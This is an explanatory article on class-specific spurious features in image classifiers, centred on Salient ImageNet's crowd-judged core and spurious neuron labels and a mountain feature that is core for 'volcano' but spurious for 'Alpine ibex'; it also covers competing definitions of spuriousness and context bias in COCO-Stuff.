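# Class-specific spurious features: why a feature that misleads for one label can be essential for another

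## What core and spurious features are

A mountain in the background of a photograph can help an image classifier recognise an Alpine ibex, but it is an unreliable cue, because some ibexes live in zoos and most mountains have no ibex on them. The same mountain is a sound reason to label a photograph "volcano", since a volcano is a mountain. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows one feature inside a neural network that has both roles. The feature is spurious for the ibex because it only tends to appear alongside the animal, and core for the volcano because it is part of the volcano itself.

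A classifier that relies on spurious features can score well on a standard test and still fail when an object appears outside its usual surroundings. The same feature can mislead a classifier about one class but be essential for recognizing another.

### From an image to a class score

An image classifier assigns each image a label, or class, from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the work on this topic, has 1,000 classes with roughly 1,300 training photographs in each. A common network for it, ResNet-50, passes the pixels through many layers to produce a list of 2,048 numbers. This list is the output of the penultimate layer, the last stage before the class scores. Here $r(x)$ denotes the list for image $x$, and $r_j(x)$ denotes its $j$-th entry. Each entry is the activation of one neuron and is usually called a neural feature. A visual attribute is something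 a person can see in the image, such as a mountain, water or fingers. In networks trained to be robust to small deliberate changes in the input, a neural feature often responds to one recognisable visual attribute, so it can be named after that attribute, as in "mountain feature".

The score of class $k$, its logit, is a weighted sum of these activations. In slightly different symbols, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write it as

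$$\text{logit}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, r_j(x) + b_k$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight of feature $j$ for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. A final step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so a higher logit for one class lowers the probability of all the others.

All classes share the activations $r_j(x)$, but each of the thousand classes has its own row of weights. Suppose the mountain feature has an activation of 2 on some photograph, and its weight is 0.6 for "volcano", 0.3 for "Alpine ibex" and −0.1 for "goldfish" (these numbers are invented). The feature then adds 1.2 to the volcano score and 0.6 to the ibex score, and subtracts 0.2 from the goldfish score.

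### Why training picks up the background

The weights come from training, and the ordinary method is empirical risk minimization (ERM): choose the network's parameters $\theta$ so as to make the average loss on the training data as small as possible,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. Nothing in the formula marks which pixels belong to the object, so the network can lower the loss by using any pattern that helps predict the label, wherever it lies in the image.

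*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. If 90% of the cows stand on grass, no camel does, and the two animals are equally common, a rule that uses the ground alone labels 95% of the pictures correctly. Even a network that detects the shape of a cow fairly well can gain by giving grass some weight, because this raises the probability of "cow" on nearly all the cow pictures and makes few predictions worse.

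Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add that ERM favours an attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is also easier to learn than the object itself. A patch of green is easier to learn than an animal seen from any angle. The training set alone does not determine which features a model learns. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the optimisation finds. A test set drawn from the same photographs will not expose the shortcut, since most of its cows also stand on grass.

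### Part of the object, or merely near it

The definitions behind the ibex and the volcano come from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022). A core attribute of a class is "always a part of the object definition". A spurious attribute is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it. The paper's examples of spurious attributes include fingers for the class "band aid", food for "plate", flowers for "butterfly" and a vase for "potter's wheel".

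Singla and Feizi chose this wording after an early trial in which they told crowd workers that an attribute is spurious if removing it would not change the label. The workers reasonably marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible legs is still recognisable as a dog. Singla and Feizi then asked instead whether the attribute is part of the object. Legs are part of a dog even if nobody needs to see them to identify it. "Always" therefore has to apply to the object and not to the photograph, which may crop the legs out.

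The drawback of this change is that whether an attribute belongs to an object now depends on what people take the object to be. Bell and Wang object that *Salient ImageNet* leaves this undefined when it appeals to the "relevant" definition of the object. Nobody will dispute that legs are part of a dog, but a space bar is a harder case. The workers judged the surrounding keys to be spurious for it, though someone who thinks of a space bar as part of a keyboard might hesitate to agree.

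An appendix to *Salient ImageNet* offers a more formal version. Let $L$ be the label, $C$ the core features and $S$ the spurious features, all of them random variables. The requirement is that $L$ and $S$ are independent once $C$ is given:

$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C)$$

Once the core features are known, the spurious ones add no information about the label. This structure goes back to *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), where the core features determine both the label and the spurious feature. In the paper's simplest model, both are linear functions of the core features. The label and the spurious feature then correlate because they share a cause, even though neither causes the other. Singla and Feizi connect this with Reichenbach's common cause principle from the philosophy of science. Under this principle, if two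 things are correlated and neither causes the other, they share a cause and become independent once that cause is taken into account.

They also concede that the formal definition is incomplete, because in practice there may be confounding factors that the three variables leave out. For example, cows and grass appear together in pictures because both are found on farms, but the farm is not one of the variables. Another difficulty arises when the core features are hard to see. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi give the example of a matchstick whose flame is so bright that it hides the stick. The flame is spurious by their definition, yet in such a picture it is good evidence that a matchstick is there. The independence condition holds only when the core features are fully visible, so a spurious feature can still be useful when they are not.

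The formal version also has to apply to one class at a time. If $L$ ranged over all 1,000 classes, the mountain would have to be in both $C$, because of the volcano, and $S$, because of the ibex. The solution is to let $L$ stand for a yes-or-no question, such as "is there an ibex?", and to sort the features again for each question.

### Spurious as "not causal"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two things vary together by coincidence or because a third thing drives both, not because one causes the other. Some work on image classifiers keeps to this sense. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, requires that neither the feature nor the class cause the other. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, likewise require a spurious feature to be "causally unrelated to the desired class", and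 give food on plates as their example. They contrast it with an "overemphasized" feature, which is causally related to the class but which the network relies on too much. For example, the network they studied was more likely to miss a purse when no buckle was visible.

The causal sense and the part-of-the-object sense of "spurious" give the same result for food and plates, but different results for the vase and the potter's wheel. Singla and Feizi count the vase as spurious because it is not part of the wheel. But a potter's wheel helps to make the vase that stands on it, so the vase is not spurious on a plain reading of "causally unrelated".

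The citation "Singla et al. 2021" is ambiguous because it can refer to two papers with an author in common. One is by Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi. It first appeared online in October 2021 as "Causal ImageNet" and was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 as "Salient ImageNet". The other is the paper with the purse and the buckle, which Singla wrote with four researchers at Microsoft and presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021. It introduces Barlow, a method that looks for visual attributes whose presence or absence goes with a high rate of misclassification. When *Salient ImageNet* cites "Singla et al. (2021)", it means the Barlow paper. The two papers use similar tools but define "spurious" differently, so attributing one paper's definition to the other would be an error.

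Neuhaus and colleagues, who remark that a proper definition is difficult, use a weaker condition. A feature is correlated with a class if it appears in some images that contain an object of that class and in some that don't, so that seeing the feature does not imply that the object is there. It becomes spurious when the classifier picks it up as a feature of the class, and harmful when it is enough to trigger the class with no such object in the image, as when a bird feeder alone produces the answer "hummingbird". The condition fits the bird feeder well, but read literally it also covers the mountain in the case of the volcano, since many mountains are not volcanoes. Many core features, like spurious ones, do not guarantee that the object is present, so the two differ only in whether the feature belongs to the object.

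### Spurious as "liable to change"

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. To make this testable, they divide the data into environments, which are sources of data such as countries, hospitals or measuring instruments. The correlations between features and labels are fixed within each environment but may differ between environments. In their example, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one environment and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and green is strong in both, but it counts as spurious because its strength varies between them.

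Bell and Wang take a real example from a 2018 study of chest X-rays from three American hospitals. A network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Because the token's position differed slightly between hospitals, as did the share of patients with pneumonia, the token helped predict the disease. It would not help at a new hospital where technicians place the token differently.

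This sense and the part-of-the-object sense classify the keys around a space bar differently. Keys surround the space bar on practically every keyboard in every country, so the correlation is about as stable as any in ImageNet, and comparing environments would give no reason to discard it. Singla and Feizi still count the keys as spurious because they are not part of the space bar.

It also disagrees with the causal sense. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon drives both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable enough to make useful predictions. The reverse happens in a small numerical model from Arjovsky and colleagues, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ multiplies it by 1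 in every environment. The best prediction from $X_2$ multiplies it by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{2})$, where $\sigma^2$ is a noise level that depends on the environment. This multiplier is about 0.95 when $\sigma^2$ is 10, and 0.98 when it is 20. So although $X_2$ is a direct effect of $Y$, its correlation with $Y$ is spurious in their sense because the multiplier changes between environments.

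Few authors explicitly choose one sense of "spurious". Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that 126 considered whether a correlation carries over to new data and 104 considered whether it is relevant to the task, with some papers counted in both groups. Only 12 relied on causation.

### A role for each pair of class and feature

The part-of-the-object definition is the one that makes sense of the ibex and the volcano, and it has a consequence for how one may use the word. It sorts pairs, each made up of a class and a feature. One can lay the pairs out as a table with a row for every class and a column for every feature:

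| Class | Mountain | Limbs | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine ibex | spurious | core | – |
| Volcano | core | – | – |
| Dog | – | core | – |
| Plate | – | – | spurious |

A dash marks a feature that is neither part of the object nor regularly found with it. The mountain column contains both "core" and "spurious", so the statement "the mountain is a spurious feature" is incomplete unless it names the class, as in "spurious for the ibex".

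Other authors also write spurious correlations as pairs. Ye and colleagues use the notation ⟨y, a⟩ for a label and an attribute, and note that one attribute may form pairs with several labels. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, count a pair as spurious when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The mountain and the volcano would also count as spurious by that test alone. Ravuru and Srivastava can filter out patterns that appear in too large a share of a label's examples, because they consider these patterns part of the label's definition. Someone therefore still has to decide whether the attribute in a pair is core or spurious for that label.

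Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on which classes the table contains. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a freshwater fish, in which a person holds up the catch. ImageNet has classes for "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so the person can only be a spurious feature that appears with the fish. Adding an "angler" class would give the table a row in which the same person is a core feature.

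This table of roles has one row per class and one column per feature, like the table of weights $w_{kj}$ in the classifier's last layer. ERM learns the weights from correlations in the training data and can give a large positive weight to a feature that is spurious for a class as easily as to one that is core, so the roles have to be determined some other way. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the full table has about two million cells, and crowd workers have judged 5,000 of them.

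## How Salient ImageNet decides whether a feature is core or spurious for a class

The 5,000 judged cells come from a procedure that Singla and Feizi first applied to part of ImageNet in 2021 and, with Mazda Moayeri, extended to all of it in 2022. They take a network whose neurons people can interpret and pick the five neurons that contribute most to each class. Five crowd workers then judge whether each neuron responds to part of the object. A second study checks whether the neuron responds to the same thing in many more images than the workers saw.

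### A network with readable neurons

The features come from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, a variant of ERM that minimises the loss on the worst small change to each image instead of the loss on the image itself:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $\varepsilon$ limits its size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Singla and Feizi use $\varepsilon = 3$. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, shifts each colour value by about two of the 255 brightness steps, which a person would hardly notice.

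This training was meant as a defence against tampering, but it also makes the neurons easier to interpret. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its penultimate-layer activations matched those of a quite different photograph. With an ordinary network, the adjusted picture still looked almost exactly like the original, while with a robust network it came to resemble the second photograph, so similar activations did mean similar content. They also adjusted images to maximise a single neuron's activation. This mostly produced meaningless patterns in the ordinary network, but in the robust one it produced recognisable things such as stripes or red limbs, and each neuron produced the same thing whichever image they started from. Their explanation is that a network that has to ignore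 changes people ignore is pushed towards the features people use.

Robustness lowers the accuracy of the network behind Salient ImageNet. In a comparison by Neuhaus and colleagues, the robust network labels 57.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 labels 81.2% correctly. Singla and Feizi therefore use the robust network only to detect visual attributes. They test separately whether an ordinary classifier relies on the same attributes by adding noise to parts of the images.

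### Five neurons out of 2,048

Asking people about all 2,048 neurons for every class would be far too expensive, so Singla and Feizi rank the neurons by an importance score. For class $k$ they collect the training images that the robust network labels $k$, and average the activation of neuron $j$ over them. They then multiply this average, $\bar r_j^{(k)}$, by the neuron's weight for the class:

$$\mathrm{IV}_{kj} = \bar r_j^{(k)} \, w_{kj}$$

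The sum of these scores over all neurons, plus the constant $b_k$, is the average logit of class $k$ on those images. Each score is therefore the neuron's average contribution to that logit. The table gives an example for "Alpine ibex" with invented numbers and the same weight for the mountain feature as before.

| Feature | Mean activation | Weight for "Alpine ibex" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
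| Horns | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Mountain | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Fur | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Zoo fence | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The mountain ranks second despite having the smallest weight in the table, because mountains appear in so many of the pictures. If its mean activation on volcano pictures is 2.0, its importance for "volcano" is 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the same neuron may well be among the top five for both classes.

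The fence row shows a weakness of averaging. Suppose the fence neuron has an activation of 2 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest. It adds 1.8 to the ibex score on the pictures with a fence, which is a very large contribution, but its average contribution is only 0.18. If five other neurons have higher averages, no worker sees the fence neuron.

### Why not start from the network's mistakes?

Barlow, the earlier method by Singla and colleagues, instead selects features that help predict when the network fails. It takes all images with a given label, or all images to which the network gives that label, and records whether the network got each one wrong. It then keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information with this record, meaning those whose activations most reduce uncertainty about whether the network fails. A decision tree at most three questions deep splits the images by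 these activations to find groups with many errors.

For example, of the training images that an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, 20.9% showed something else. Among those in which a feature for dog collars was weak, the share rose to 31.8%. This helps engineers see where a classifier fails. Using a single question per tree and images grouped by label, Barlow found, in 59.6% of the classes, a group of images that had an error rate more than ten percentage points above the class average and contained over a fifth of the class's errors.

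Barlow has little to work with when a class has few errors. Let $E$ be 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $R_j$ be the activation of feature $j$. The mutual information is

$$I(R_j; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid R_j) \le H(E)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For purses, on which the same network was wrong 30.9% of the time, $H(E)$ is about 0.89 bits. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 95.4% of drakes (male ducks) right, which leaves at most 0.27 bits. For a class with no errors at all, the mutual information is zero for every feature.

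The network may recognise drakes mainly by the water around them, as noise tests suggest. If nearly all the pictures contain water, including those the network gets wrong, the water feature does not predict errors, so Barlow misses it. The importance score avoids this problem because it measures how much a neuron contributes to predicting the class, whether or not the prediction is correct.

### Showing a neuron to a person

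To show workers what a neuron responds to, Singla and Feizi combine three kinds of picture:

- **Most activating images.** These are the five images on which the neuron is most active, out of those that the robust network assigns to the class. Whatever they have in common is a first guess at the attribute.
- **Heatmaps.** Just before the penultimate layer, the network holds a small grid of values for each neuron, and the neuron's activation is the average over that grid. Singla and Feizi rescale the grid to run from 0 to 1, stretch it to the size of the image and lay it on top, with the strongest regions in red.
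- **Feature attacks.** Starting from each of the five images, an algorithm changes the pixels in 25 steps so as to increase the neuron's activation, which exaggerates the attribute.

One kind of picture can clarify a feature that another leaves ambiguous. In one set of images that all contain sky, water and ground, the heatmaps highlight the ground. In another set, the red region of the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but the feature attack makes more wires appear, suggesting that the feature is the wires.

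The workers relied mostly on the heatmaps. Singla and Feizi had told them to use the feature attack only when the heatmap was unclear, and in their written reasons the workers used the word "highlighted" (for the heatmaps) more than 1,200 times and "amplified" (for the attacks) only 29 times. The workers may also have preferred the heatmaps. In the crowd study for Barlow, where workers did not have to decide whether a feature was core or spurious, 43% of answers named the heatmaps as the most useful view, 18% the feature attacks and 32% both.

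### The question and the vote

The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One half of the screen showed the neuron. The other described the class, with its names, a dictionary definition, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs. The workers then had to say whether the red region was on

- some part of the main object,
- some other object, or
- the background.

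The workers also rated their confidence and explained their answers, and Singla and Feizi rejected short or generic explanations. For the class "barn spider", for example, all five workers answered that one neuron focused on the spider's legs, so the neuron is core for that class.

Five workers judged each pair of class and neuron. The pair counts as spurious if at least three of them chose "other object" or "background", and as core otherwise. Votes for those two answers are added together, so a pair with two votes for the main object, two for another object and one for the background is spurious.

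Each task covers only one class. If the same neuron is among the top five for another class, it goes through a separate vote, with a new description and five new photographs from the images that the network assigns to that class. One column of the table can therefore contain both verdicts, but this doesn't establish whether the neuron responds to the same attribute in both sets of images.

In 2021, Singla and Feizi ran the vote for 232 classes. They chose the 50 classes with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest under several measures, so the sample favored extremes. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs spurious and 1,000 core, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. In the earlier Barlow study, one of 14 machine-learning practitioners had remarked that a feature for "seat belt"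 looked like a hair detector.

### From five images to 65

A verdict based on five photographs would be of limited use if the neuron responded to something else in other images. Singla and Feizi therefore took, for each pair, the 65 training images with the class label that activated the neuron most, or 5% of the images in a typical class. Each image's heatmap serves as a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1, that marks where the attribute is. The result is the original Salient ImageNet, with 52,521 images. That is about 226 per class, fewer than the 325 in five separate sets of 65, because many images belong to more than one set.

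The 2021 study checked the masks by showing workers the top five and bottom five images from each set of 65 and asking whether the heatmaps focused on the same attribute. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs (95%), most of the five workers said they did. The study did not run this check on core pairs. The check tested only whether the neuron keeps responding to the same attribute. Workers did not vote again on whether that attribute is part of the object.

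### All 1,000 classes

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi repeated the vote for the remaining 768 classes in 2022 and merged the results into a data set called Salient ImageNet-1M.

| | 2021 | Added in 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 768 | 1,000 |
| Pairs judged | 1,160 | 3,840 | 5,000 |
| Core | 1,000 | 3,372 | 4,370* |
| Spurious | 160 | 468 | 630* |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | – | 357 |
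| Classes with all five spurious | 3 | – | 15 |

\* The paper's totals differ by two from the sum of the two rounds, in opposite directions.

The share of spurious pairs was 13.8% in the first round and 12.2% in the second, so the unusual choice of classes in 2021 had not affected the share much.

The new, harder check covered the top 260 images for each pair, a fifth of the class. Workers compared heatmaps from the five of these images with the lowest activation and ten drawn at random from the rest. Overall, 95.26% of pairs passed, including 96.48% of core pairs but only 86.83% of spurious ones. The paper is inconsistent about the pass mark, which is a majority of the five workers in the main text and at least four of them in an appendix.

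A plausible reason for the gap is that most pictures of an object show its parts, while its surroundings vary. If only 150 ibex photographs showed a mountain, a set of 260 would include some without one, and in those the heatmap would highlight something else. The higher rate for spurious pairs in 2021, with only 65 images per pair, fits this explanation, although the classes and the design of the check also changed.

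The data set's website, the University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset*, lists 6,405,835 masks, five for each training image in ImageNet. About four-fifths of the masks are outside the top 260 that workers sampled, and Singla, Moayeri and Feizi warn that these may be of lower quality. Later users have trusted the verdicts and the masks to different degrees. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), a paper on explaining what image classifiers respond to, adopts the majority verdicts unchanged but uses the workers' written descriptions to locate the spurious objects again. It discards masks that cover more than a quarter of the image.

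### What the procedure can miss

The clearest limit is that the method examines only five neurons per class. In the 2021 data, spurious features turned up at every rank from first to fifth, with at least 19 at each, and were more common at ranks four and five. There is no reason to think they stop there, and Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough analysis may need more than five neurons. The data can show that a feature is core for one class and spurious for another only if its neuron is in the top five for both.

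Neuhaus and colleagues report that a bird feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, yet none of the top five neurons for "hummingbird" picks it out. Of the 100 classes in their collection of spurious features, 46 have no spurious feature in Salient ImageNet. This is not a miss rate for ImageNet as a whole, because they chose the 100 classes from those where they had found a spurious feature. One of the 46 is "freight car", where they found graffiti, even though the instructions to the Salient ImageNet workers used graffiti on a freight car as an example of something that is not part of the object.

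The five neurons can also be near-duplicates. For "badger", three of them had exactly the same five most activating images, so workers in effect judged one feature three times. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid much of this duplication by examining combinations of neurons that vary independently within a class. *SpurLens* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, uses GPT-4 instead of neurons to generate 32 possible spurious features per class. The list is longer but limited to what a language model generates, whereas a neuron can reveal a cue nobody would have guessed.

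The method may miss some attributes no matter how many neurons it covers. Heatmaps and feature attacks show where something is in an image, so they work for features such as water or fingers. Singla and Feizi warn that they may not work for attributes such as a person's gender or race, which have no particular location in the image.

The verdicts also depend on what the workers regard as part of the object, and a majority verdict doesn't show how close the votes were. For "groom", Neuhaus and colleagues found four neurons with nearly the same images and heatmaps. Workers judged three of them spurious and one core, but three of the four votes were three to two, so one different answer would have changed the verdict in any of those close votes. It is also hard to decide what counts as part of the object when a class names a scene. Workers found a spurious feature for "lakeside", but a lakeside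 would be background in most other photographs, as would the valley and the volcano, the classes for which the mountain is core.

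## Evidence that one feature is core for some labels and spurious for others

The clearest published case of a feature that is core for some labels and spurious for others is the mountain. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi begin their 2022 paper with a neuron of the robust network that is among the five most important for six ImageNet classes. Crowd workers judged it spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", and core for three classes that the paper calls mountains, valley and volcano. (ImageNet has no class named "mountain", so the first of these is probably "alp".) A figure in the paper shows the neuron's heatmaps and feature attacks for these classes.

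The paper describes the attribute as "likely" a mountain. That name is the researchers' interpretation of the pictures, since nobody asked the workers whether the ibex and volcano photographs show the same thing.

### What the 2021 and 2022 papers report

Singla and Feizi (2021) sorted features into core and spurious separately for each class, so a neuron could be core for one class and spurious for another, but they did not report such a case. They counted the spurious neurons that each pair of classes shares and illustrated two examples: tree branches, shared by "titi" (a South American monkey) and "junco" (a small bird), and food, shared by "plate" and "ice cream".

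The food example is odd because ice cream is food. The "spurious" label is correct if the neuron responds to fruit or cake served alongside the ice cream, but if it responds to the ice cream itself, it should be labeled core for that class.

Both papers use the same robust network and print neuron numbers in their captions, so matching the numbers reveals more overlaps. The table lists some of them. "Probably" marks an attribute that is a guess based on the classes and the papers' other examples.

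| Neuron | Spurious for | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1541 | titi, junco | tree branches |
| 2025 | plate, ice cream | food |
| 925 | drake, black swan, American coot, red-breasted merganser, hippopotamus | probably water |
| 1797 | bee, admiral, sulphur butterfly | probably flowers |
| 1986 | matchstick, lighter | probably a flame |

No neuron appears as both core and spurious in these captions. But the captions cover over a hundred spurious pairs and only about twenty of the 4,370 core pairs, so they would miss most neurons that are core for one label and spurious for another.

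### How many neurons have a double role?

Neither paper gives a count of the neurons that are core for some classes and spurious for others. Neuhaus and colleagues write only that "some neurons" have both labels, so the mountain neuron is not the only one. Singla and Feizi released the anonymised results of their crowd study, so anyone could group the verdicts for the first 232 classes by neuron and count the neurons with at least one core and one spurious verdict. Doing the same with all 5,000 verdicts would give a figure for all of ImageNet. That figure could not exceed 630, the number of spurious verdicts, and would be lower because neurons such as 925 have several spurious verdicts each.

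Such a count would need a baseline. About 12.6% of the 5,000 verdicts are "spurious". If the verdict had nothing to do with which neuron the workers were looking at, a neuron judged for three classes would have mixed verdicts with probability

$$1 - 0.874^3 - 0.126^3 \approx 0.33$$

A count far below this baseline would suggest that most neurons have the same role for every label they matter to, and that the mountain is an exception. It still would not show how many of the mixed neurons respond to a single attribute.

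### One attribute or two?

Neuhaus and colleagues doubt that every neuron labeled core for some classes and spurious for others represents a single visual attribute. They point out that the network has only 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, and that some neurons have both labels "even though the images are quite different". Suppose a neuron responds to wire mesh in pictures of hamsters and to scales in pictures of fish (an invented example). Workers would correctly call it spurious for the hamster and core for the fish, but no visual attribute would have changed its role, because the neuron responds to a different one in each class.

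With five neurons for each of 1,000 classes, classes have to share neurons, and each neuron serves at least 2.4 classes on average. But a shared neuron can mean the same thing for each class, since many classes have attributes in common. For example, neuron 925 serves at least five classes, and a response to water would explain all five.

Voting error is a third possible explanation, as the inconsistent verdicts on near-identical neurons for "groom" suggest. Suppose an attribute is ambiguous, and each worker has a 60% chance of calling it spurious. The majority of a five-worker panel will then call it spurious 68% of the time, and two separate panels will reach different verdicts 43% of the time. If each worker has a 90% chance of calling it spurious, two panels will disagree less than 2% of the time.

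Three tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Test | One attribute with two roles | Two attributes sharing a neuron | Voting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show workers heatmaps from both classes side by side | Same attribute | Different attributes | Same attribute |
| Run a feature attack on photographs from both classes | The same thing appears | Different things appear | The same thing appears |
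| Repeat both votes with many more workers | Verdicts still differ | Verdicts still differ | Verdicts probably agree |

The first test would be easy to run. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi already asked workers whether sets of heatmaps focused on the same attribute, but every set came from a single class. A neuron that responds to mesh in all the hamster pictures and to scales in all the fish pictures would pass that check for both classes, even though it responds to a different attribute in each.

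The method of Neuhaus and colleagues avoids the problem of shared neurons but does not test whether a feature is core for one class and spurious for another. It multiplies the activations by one class's weights before combining neurons into components, so a component for "hummingbird" has no direct counterpart for "bee". Researchers can still measure a component on pictures from outside its class, as Neuhaus and colleagues did when they searched nine million photographs for spurious features. Someone could find a mountain component for the ibex and check whether volcano photographs score highly on it.

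The mountain neuron most plausibly responds to a single attribute. Ibexes and marmots live on mountains, people ski on them, and the three core classes are mountains or the land between them. If the neuron responded to two unrelated attributes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to occur in mountain scenery. It might respond to something narrower, such as a rocky slope or a ridge against the sky, but that would still be one attribute with two roles. Voting error is also unlikely, because the verdicts split as expected from the definitions. Still, this is a single example, chosen for its clarity, and it does not show what the other mixed neurons respond to.

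Recent work on language models suggests that neurons with several unrelated meanings may be less common than researchers had assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

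These results are only weak evidence about an image classifier, which has a different design and learns from different data. Even if the 90% figure carried over, about 200 of the 2,048 neurons would have no single main function, enough to account for many mixed verdicts. A neuron can also distort the count by responding to mesh in one photograph and scales in another, even if it never combines the two in one picture. The experiments by Engstrom and colleagues are more relevant, because they used robust image networks and found that maximising a neuron produced the same pattern from different starting images. But they did not compare classes in which the neuron has opposite roles.

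### Attributes that are classes themselves

The objection about neurons does not apply when people have labelled the attribute directly. In ImageNet, a vase is spurious for the class "potter's wheel" but core for the class "vase". This follows from the labels and the definitions, so it does not depend on what any neuron responds to.

A longer list of classes produces more features that are core for one label and spurious for another. The 1,000 classes used so far, known as ImageNet-1k, come from ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000. Neuhaus and colleagues note that three of their spurious features are classes in the larger collection: flags (spurious for "flagpole"), bird feeders (for "hummingbird") and eucalyptus (for "koala"). The eucalyptus match is looser because the koala's spurious feature also includes other plants.

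They conclude that these features "should no longer be spurious" for the original classes. But under the part-of-the-object definition, a flag is still spurious for "flagpole" after someone adds a "flag" class. The flag is now also a core feature for the new class, and training on that class pushes the network to distinguish the flag from the pole.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether the larger set of classes helps, using photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. They scored each class by the probability that a network predicts the class more strongly for a random test photograph of it than for a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over 100 classes for four network designs.

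| Network | Trained on 1k only | Trained on 21k, then on 1k | Trained on 21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| Swin-B | – | 0.877 | 0.808 |

For the first three designs, training on ImageNet-21k improves the score, and further training on the shorter list of classes reverses part of the gain. Swin-B shows the opposite pattern, although the paper's text describes it as following the same one.

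The extra classes may not be the reason for the improvement. An EfficientNet-B5's score rose from about 0.83 to 0.924 with extra photographs from a different collection, JFT-300M, and a semi-supervised method. For "flagpole" specifically, the ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k, which has separate classes for flags and flagpoles, scores much better than the versions limited to 1,000 classes. Its score is still low, so having a label for each object did not fully teach the network to separate them.

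### When one label is another label's context

In multi-label data, each photograph has a label for every listed thing it contains, so an object named by one label can be part of the background for another. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) studied this in COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes with 171 labels. Its training data has 2,209 photographs of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one. A person is not part of a ski, so this feature is spurious for the label "skis", but it is core for the label "person".

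To find the labels that depend most on their context, Singh and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and measured how much its confidence in label $b$ changes with the presence of another label $z$:

$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ but without } z}$$

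A bias of 2 means that the classifier is on average twice as confident about $b$ when $z is also present. A high bias of "skis" towards "person" does not imply a high bias of "person" towards "skis". For each label $b$, Singh and colleagues took the $z$ with the highest bias among those present in at least 20% of the images of $b$. They then kept the 20 most biased pairs. In nine of these, the context $z$ is a person.

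The table shows eight of the pairs. The last two columns give average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks images with the label above images without it. The maximum is 100.

| Label | Context | Bias | Precision without context | Precision with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | person | 2.28 | 2.8 | 91.5 |
| Skateboard | person | 7.36 | 14.8 | 91.3 |
| Car | road | 1.94 | 36.7 | 79.7 |
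| Keyboard | mouse | 2.25 | 44.6 | 85.0 |
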